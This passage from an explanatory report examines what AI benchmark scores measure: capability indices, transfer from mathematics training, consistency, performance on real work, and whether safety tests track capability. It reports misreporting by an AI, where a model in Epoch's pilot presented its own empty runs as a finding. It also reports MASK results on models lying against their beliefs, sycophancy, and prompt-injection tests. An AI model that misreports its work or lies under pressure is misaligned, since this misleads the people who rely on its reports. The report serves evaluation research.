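If one component holds so much of the variation, it is tempting to give each model a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

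Ho and colleagues fitted their method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It also publishes a separate index for mathematics. If a model has 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are typical of a model with an overall score of 160.

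The single number predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the equation includes only one capability, so a good fit cannot prove that models have only one. The errors also followed a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several of them scoring lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

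### One ability, or many improved together?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many abilities that developers have to improve separately, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

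The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general skill. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early large language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after training on ordinary web text. Benchmark scores would look much the same whether a model's skill was narrow or general.

The second component in Epoch's data gives a small hint that skill in advanced mathematics and skill at acting as an agent need separate work. Models score high on this component if they are good at tests of acting as an agent, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional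 at advanced mathematics.

Epoch considers this weak evidence, with good reason. The component was barely larger than one that random data would produce. Many of the scores were missing, so Epoch estimated them from similar models. The meaning of a small component can also change with the sample. *BenchScope* (2026) found that only the first two components of a coding benchmark were stable across different sets of models. Even a strong shared ability would leave room for some specialisation.

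A better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for and check whether scores on it follow the general component. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what was in a model's training data and so don't know what is unusual for it.

### Size and release date

Scores on different tasks can also correlate because some models are much larger than others. Kearns examined this using 19 varied reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the part of each score that a model's number of parameters predicted. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

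Kearns then built a model that accounts for size and measurement error together. Principal component analysis treats every difference in scores as a real difference between models, even if it comes from luck or a faulty question. Kearns instead writes the score on test *b* as

score_b = L_b1F₁ + L_b2F₂ + … + e_b, with F_k = w_k log n + u_k.

Each *F* is a capability, each *L* is how much the test draws on it, and *e* is error. Each capability depends partly on the number of parameters, *n*, and partly on other factors, *u*. He first transforms the scores to allow for how they flatten out near 0% and 100%.

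An ordinary factor analysis of the same data had produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the new model, the two largest factors hold 41% and 36%. This change seems to come mostly from transforming the scores, although Kearns credits it to separating size from capability. His own version with transformed scores and no term for size gave 41% and 37%. The single dominant factor therefore looks partly like a product of the statistical method.

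Modelling size gave a better balance between fit and simplicity. The full model also predicted scores on tasks that were not used to fit it with less error than a method based on principal components (1.156 against 1.473). However, the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Removing the effect of date reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no reduction. Zhu also tried to predict each of four tests of professional and agent work from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors accounted for 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of what these tests have in common,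 and what it misses is small and hard to identify.

### Training on mathematics alone

An experiment can avoid the problem of common causes by comparing versions of the same model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first examined more than 20 published models that had been tuned for reasoning. Those trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost some. But most of the models trained with supervised fine-tuning started from versions already trained to follow instructions, which had more skills to lose, while those trained with reinforcement learning started from base models.

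They therefore trained one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, in both ways on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote out solutions, and the team kept those that reached the right answer for Qwen3-14B to imitate. For reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B wrote 16 solutions of its own to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. The training method, called GRPO, gives each solution an advantage of

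Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The team tested the resulting models on four benchmarks of mathematics, four of other kinds of reasoning (science, code, planning and healthcare exams) and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

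| Average score | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

Huan and colleagues summarise the carry-over in a transferability index. For each group of benchmarks *g*, they take the average relative gain,

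ΔR_g = average of (new score − old score) / old score,

and divide it by the relative gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math.

On the non-reasoning tests the index was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for supervised fine-tuning.

Relative gains give the most weight to tests on which the model first scored poorly. With reinforcement learning, the score on CoQA, which tests questions about a passage, rose from 10.0 to 28.2, and this accounts for almost 90% of the relative gain on the non-reasoning tests. In the group of other reasoning tests, the score on the planning test ACPBench rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without ACPBench, the average gain in that group falls from 20.8 points to 9.5 for reinforcement learning, and from 15.1 to 0.9 for supervised fine-tuning.

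It is doubtful that the model learned to plan from mathematics problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same base model and got 54.3 on ACPBench before any training. The score of 10.7 is probably so low because the model gave answers in a format that the scoring program could not read.

Some of the losses may have a similar cause. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains made-up information. Guessing yes or no would give about 50%. The fine-tuned model had learned to begin with long deliberation, and Huan and colleagues found words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" in its output even when the task was to write a resignation email. Producing deliberation instead of an answer is a problem for users, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge or skill.

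Reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than supervised fine-tuning did. In the email example, 14 words or word pieces shifted in rank compared with the base model after reinforcement learning, and 158 after supervised fine-tuning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own solutions, while supervised fine-tuning makes it copy a different model's habits.

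### Repeating the experiment

Several groups followed up on the experiment in 2026. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports the same contrast in two smaller Qwen models, each trained both ways on the same data. Other results are more mixed.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the mathematics data from the original experiment, then gave them 14 tests outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's scores on eight of the tests and lowered them on six. It raised Gemma's scores on four and lowered them on ten, though many of the changes were small. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen's scores on four and lowered them on ten, and it lowered Gemma's on all 14. Supervised fine-tuning still gave Qwen better scores than reinforcement learning did on graduate-level science questions (56.1% against 47.3%) and on the 2024 AIME competition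 (63.0% against 33.1%).

To explain why the same training helps on one task and hurts on another, Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. Let *S* be the strategies that the mathematics training favours for a new task, and *M* the strategies that actually work there. In a simplified model, they prove that the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

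π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S),

where π₀ is the probability before training. Suppose a model used strategies P, Q and R with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only Q works. If training favours Q and R, the chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If training favours P and R, it falls to zero. The real models fit this picture loosely. The average number of different strategies that Qwen used in 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although about 13% of its responses used one that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts.

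Supervised fine-tuning also does much better under other conditions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data they saw the same weak carry-over as Huan and colleagues. They then continued for eight passes, and many of the scores that had dropped recovered and went past their starting point. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. HaluEval reached 72.8%, so the collapse to 2.3% was not an inevitable result of the method. (The same training did weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests.)

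The results depended on the solutions as well as the problems. When the team trained the model on short, human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same questions, its coding score fell to 20.4%, and both mathematics scores fell slightly. Another version of the model trained only on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose to 53.0%, although the game involves no science. Ren, Wang and colleagues think the model picked up general habits such as checking its work and returning to an earlier step after a mistake. Weaker models benefited less, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse.

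The Countdown result is better evidence for a shared ability than any correlation between benchmarks, because the training didn't include the subject of the test. But this ability seems to be a way of working through problems, and it doesn't help with every task. The instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 61.3% after the same training.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning far more data. In their set-up, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they matched the total number of attempts, including those with wrong answers, the gains from supervised fine-tuning carried over to other tasks about as well, and slightly better with the best mixture of data. However, 90% of that mixture came from a model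 already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that developers could do without reinforcement learning.

Part of what looks like carry-over from mathematics may be a general effect of reinforcement learning, which brings out abilities the base model already had. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring the responses, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

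All these experiments used fairly small open models. Leading developers train their models on mathematics, code and much else at once, so nobody outside those companies can tell how much of a leading model's skill at other tasks came from training on mathematics.

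## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real use?

A customer choosing a model needs to know whether the one with the higher score will do the job better, and how often it will fail. Both are questions of predictive validity. The customer rarely needs to know why a model's skills go together.

A benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores are far from the share of real work each model can complete. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, and an architect's office finds that they can finish 5%, 10% and 15% of its projects. The ranking is the same, but anyone who took 90% as the share of projects the best model could finish would have an estimate six times too high.

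### Consistency over repeated tries

Most benchmark scores are averages over single attempts. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and someone asks it every question five times. If each attempt at each question has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the model gets all five attempts right on about 86% of the questions (0.97⁵).

If *p_q* is the model's chance of answering question *q* correctly, the share of questions on which it gets all five attempts right is the average of *p_q*⁵. For a given score, this share is higher if the errors cluster on a few questions, so three models with the same score can behave quite differently.

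| Where the errors fall | Right on one try | Right on all five | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all questions | 97% | 85.9% | 99.97% |
| On a tenth of the questions, each answered correctly 70% of the time | 97% | 91.7% | 98.4% |
| On 3% of the questions, always answered wrongly | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Asking the model the same question five times and taking the most common answer removes nearly all of the scattered errors, but it doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong, which a user can at least learn to avoid.

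Errors cluster on particular questions, at least in one small model. Hu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each question in six benchmarks 50 times, split the answers at random into two halves, and compared each question's success rate in one half with its rate in the other. The rank correlation was at least 0.85 on every benchmark. It would have been close to zero if all questions had carried the same risk of error.

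*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, tested consistency in much stronger models. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

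The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a strict measure, which requires correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On a lenient measure, which requires only one success within four tries, all five scored 100%. So they could solve these families, but not reliably. The gap between the strict and lenient scores was 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least.

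The resemblance to the 86% in the worked example is a coincidence, because the strict measure requires 16 right answers per family (four tries at each of four variants) rather than five right answers to one question. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would complete only 61% of families without a mistake, so the errors must have been concentrated in a minority of families.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text. A firm that gives a model only text would avoid those failures. Kelly and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that makes the results look worse than everyday use would. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, which favours questions that models answer inconsistently.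 Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore shows that a model can score 97% and still be quite inconsistent, but it does not show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Agents are models that use tools such as a browser to carry out a task in many steps, and each step is another chance to fail. An agent that has a 97% chance of success at each step and never corrects a mistake will finish a 20-step task about 54% of the time. Good agents correct some of their mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic.

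*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) relays a figure from OpenAI for consistency on such work. On a test of finding and analysing figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be as low as 62.5%, if it always failed the same questions, or as high as 91%, if its errors were independent. If a company published only the single-attempt score, its customers would have to guess how consistent the model is.

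In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability by testing whether agents gave the same results on repeated runs, coped with changed conditions, failed predictably and avoided serious harm when they failed. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the finding may not hold for current ones, but it is a reason not to assume that reliability improves as much as accuracy does.

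### When people use the model

A model may be able to give a correct answer that its user never gets. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues tested this in medicine with a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. They had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, with options from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used any source they liked.

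When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

The models' knowledge got lost in the conversations because participants often left out important symptoms and did not always pick out a relevant condition when a model suggested it among several. But the models chose the wrong action almost half the time even on their own, so better conversations could not have fixed all of the bad advice about what to do.

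Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted this result. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do with a model, and neither did conversations in which another language model played the patient. This is unusually direct evidence against a benchmark's predictive validity, because the study compared benchmark scores with people's results using the same models.

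The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or press harder for an answer. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a higher exam score would not be evidence of that, because an exam question already contains the details that a patient may forget to mention.

### Code that passes its tests

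Software is a more favourable case for benchmarks, since the tasks can come from real projects. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of an open-source project and a report of a fault, and writes a fix. According to Epoch AI, one set of automated tests then checks that the fault is gone, and another checks that everything that worked before still works. Epoch estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed.

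The people who maintain such projects don't accept a change just because it passes the tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code, for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest examined 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

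Maintainers would have accepted about half of the AI's changes that had passed the tests. This figure is adjusted because reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict. To make the adjustment, METR had the maintainers also judge changes written by people and used the results as a baseline. For example, if they had accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI's, the adjusted rate for the AI would be 40/80, or 50%.

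METR found that acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's automatic scores. Some changes were rejected for poor code quality, which the tests do not measure, and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to do what they were meant to do, which the tests are supposed to catch. METR also found weaker evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than benchmark scores.

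METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise the code after getting the maintainer's comments. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones write better code. But the comparison does show that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean an agent will fix 60% of a project's bugs without further help.

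### Finished work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

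That does not mean they could do 65% of the work. If an employee had handed in the same work, Epoch would have rejected all of it or sent it back for revision. The criteria a model meets may also be the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on those requiring judgement.

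Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest general capability scores.

These are a few tasks at one organisation, and Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look less capable. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, models will always appear unable to do the job.

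Tests based on larger projects show a similar gap between partial and complete success. *AA-Briefcase*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks based on projects that last several weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met more criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources. These omissions are much harder for a busy manager to spot.

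Arithmetic explains part of the gap. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. Whether the 90% or the 12% is the better guide depends on how the customer will use the work. A rough draft that meets 18 of the criteria can save an editor hours, but a legal filing that misses two may be worthless.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and gives no credit for partial success. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it contains 240 projects, together worth $144,000, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in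 Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched eight months earlier.

Benchmarks are a better guide to the direction of progress than to the amount of work a model can finish. All three of these models beat every earlier one on the freelance projects, just as newer models have done on most benchmarks. The two leaders in Epoch's October test were also at or near the top of Epoch's capabilities index. But a model can answer nearly every question on a mathematics test and still complete less than a sixth of the freelance projects, many of which need design or video skills that the test doesn't measure.

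Hong, Burnham and Bye give further reasons for the difference. Benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and they usually set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match human work. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. The preference for easily marked tasks is probably the hardest to remove, since judging a chart or a building plan takes an expert's time.

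### Rating what a task demands

An average score also does not show which tasks a model will fail. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), which the ADeLe Team published in *Nature* in 2026, is a method for predicting this from what each task requires.

The method starts with 18 scales, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning, knowledge of particular sciences, and metacognition, which includes judging what one knows. Another scale, volume, reflects how long the task would take a person. Each scale has a written guide, based on expert advice, that describes tasks at each level. Evaluators use these guides to rate thousands of benchmark questions.

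They then run a model on the rated questions and record how often it succeeds at each level of each demand. The success rate generally falls as the demand rises, and how quickly it falls on each scale gives a profile of the model. To predict the model's result on a new task, they rate the task's demands and compare them with the profile.

For example, a model might cope with numerical reasoning up to level 4 but legal knowledge only up to level 2. It would probably answer a compound interest question correctly if the question needed level 3 numerical reasoning and no law. A question about a tax deduction might need only level 2 numerical reasoning but level 4 legal knowledge, so the model would probably get it wrong. A single mathematics score would give no reason to expect this difference.

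The team tested such predictions on 15 models using AUROC, the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average was about 0.82 on new questions from tasks the method had already seen. On unseen tasks it was 0.80, ranging from 0.73 for the smallest Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o.

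The small loss on unfamiliar tasks is a good result and suggests that the scales capture something that different tasks share. But an AUROC of 0.80 means the method still puts one pair in five in the wrong order. AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method could score well and still overestimate every chance of success. Someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised would also need to check the predicted percentages against actual success rates.

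People define the scales in advance, so the scales do not change when new models appear. Principal component analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index lack this advantage because their results depend on which models are in the sample. A method based on differences between models' scores cannot detect an ability that all the models have or that none of them has.

The ratings can also show that a benchmark's questions were poorly chosen. The team compared what the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with the demands that the questions placed on a model. Nine of the benchmarks, including collections of questions from the SAT and LSAT admissions tests, had no overlap between the two. SciBench had the most overlap, at 40%. These figures depend on the team's scales and on how it translated the makers' claims into them, so a different set of scales might show more overlap.

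We don't yet know whether ADeLe can predict performance in real use, because the unseen tasks also came from benchmarks. Those tasks didn't involve people such as a patient who forgets a symptom or a maintainer who dislikes the code. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the team acknowledges that far more powerful models and agents have appeared since. An office could rate its own tasks in the same way, but it would need to compare the predictions with the finished work before relying on them.

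## Do more capable models behave better?

A model that does its work well may still flatter its user or lie about how the work went. These problems might fade as models improve, because more capable models better understand what people want. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing models' capability scores with their results on tests of behaviour.

### Ranking models twice

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used principal component analysis to give each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each of a range of safety tests, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A correlation near +1 means that the more capable model nearly always gets the safer score, and that the safety test probably measures capability.

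For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests, correlate at about 0.82. The study's capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren, Basart and colleagues called any correlation below 0.40 low.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | +0.82 |
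| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in 80 short conversations, marked by a language model | +0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning public votes against other models | +0.62 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts written to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
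| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

These are historical results, for models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral that were current in mid-2024.

A model can do well on ETHICS by knowing what most people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it chooses to do. Ren, Basart and colleagues suggest that this may explain the contrast, since knowledge of ethics grows with capability but conduct doesn't necessarily improve. They offer the idea tentatively, because it comes from only three tests, and warn against classifying any new test this way without measuring its correlation with capability.

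The bias benchmark BBQ shows why the warning is needed. In half of its questions, as in the example of Maria and John at the gym, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model should say so. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. In the other half, the text gives the answer, so a model only needs to read carefully, and the correlation was +0.77. Both halves are labelled "bias", and according to Ren, Basart and colleagues, Google DeepMind had reported results from the second kind of question as a measure of safety.

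The negative correlations deserve some caution. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.75 to −0.13, and the true uncertainty is larger because several models came from the same family. A rank correlation also ignores how large the differences in score are. MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, so the more capable models ranked lower without behaving much worse. The sycophancy result is firmer because the correlation was almost the same (−0.66) among base models.

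About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which the paper's title calls "safetywashing". Truthfulness still matters, but the kind TruthfulQA measures will probably improve as models become more capable, so Ren, Basart and colleagues would rather see safety researchers work on problems that larger models still have.

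### Two ways to score confidence

The scoring rule can also determine whether a test tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Good calibration helps users decide which answers to check.

A popular measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence *c* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *p* be the share of right answers among those the model gives with confidence *c*. The Brier score is then the sum of two parts:

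E[(c − y)²] = E[(c − p)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

The (c − p)² term is the calibration error. The p(1 − p) term doesn't involve the model's stated confidence, and it falls from 0.25 to 0 as the success rate rises from one half to 1.

Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model is right 90% of the time but gives every answer 100% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Lower is better, so the stronger model gets the better score even though it is overconfident.

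The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, Ren, Basart and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score (again reversed so that higher is better). The correlation between accuracy and the square root of the calibration error alone was 0.20. The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same, but between models it mostly reflects differences in accuracy.

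### Honesty and accuracy

Tests of truthfulness also combine two qualities. A model that makes a false statement may be mistaken, or it may be contradicting what it says in other circumstances. TruthfulQA marks both as wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by asking each model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie.

One of the facts is that the US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also give the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement for someone the real figure would embarrass, and extract the claim it makes there. The model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if its claim differs from its belief. A model that believes the rate was 15%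 and writes 15% in the press statement is inaccurate but honest.

The full set has 1,500 such cases. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of cases in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to have more correct beliefs but contradict them more often.

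Some of that −0.60 may reflect instruction-following. In part of the test, the user asks for material that would mislead other people, and a model that follows instructions well will tend to produce it. The honesty score also counts an evasive reply as not lying, so a model can score well by evading the question. None of the leading models gave an openly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. A language model did the marking, and its verdicts matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. These problems make the exact lying rates uncertain, but a high accuracy score is still no evidence of honesty.

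### Three safety tests, three rankings

A developer building an agent can choose from many safety benchmarks and may compare models on just one. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined how much that choice matters by running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which of 571 records of agents at work are unsafe. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. Eighteen models completed all three. The fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, was run on only five models, too few to support a conclusion.

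Here are five of the 18, with 1 as the safest possible score.

| Model | Safe records recognised (R-Judge) | Attacks resisted (InjecAgent) | Harmful work not completed (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of all 18 models on AgentHarm, the second worst on InjecAgent and the worst at recognising safe records. Wang and colleagues did not expect the benchmarks to agree, because each tests different behaviours, and the disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a developer who wants the safest model will choose a different one depending on the benchmark.

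Llama 3.1 8B's first place may not reflect good behaviour. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama had the second-lowest score of the 18 models on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and may have looked safer than it is because it was bad at the tasks.

### Why always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690

R-Judge's main metric has a different fault. It is called F1, and it combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of the unsafe records that the model catches:

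F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that really are unsafe, π. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 1.054/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

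F1 does not directly count safe records that a model correctly recognises. o3-mini recognised 97% of them and Llama 3.1 8B only 4%, yet o3-mini's F1 was 0.702 and Llama's other results imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. The program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

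The metric also affects how closely R-Judge scores seem to follow capability. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was +0.76 for F1 and +0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only +0.16 for the share of safe records recognised as safe.

### Correlations that shrink

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between recognising safe records and safety on AgentHarm. Their early results, from seven models, had given a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and refusing harmful work. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The figure for 18 models is also unstable. Leaving out one developer's models changes it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

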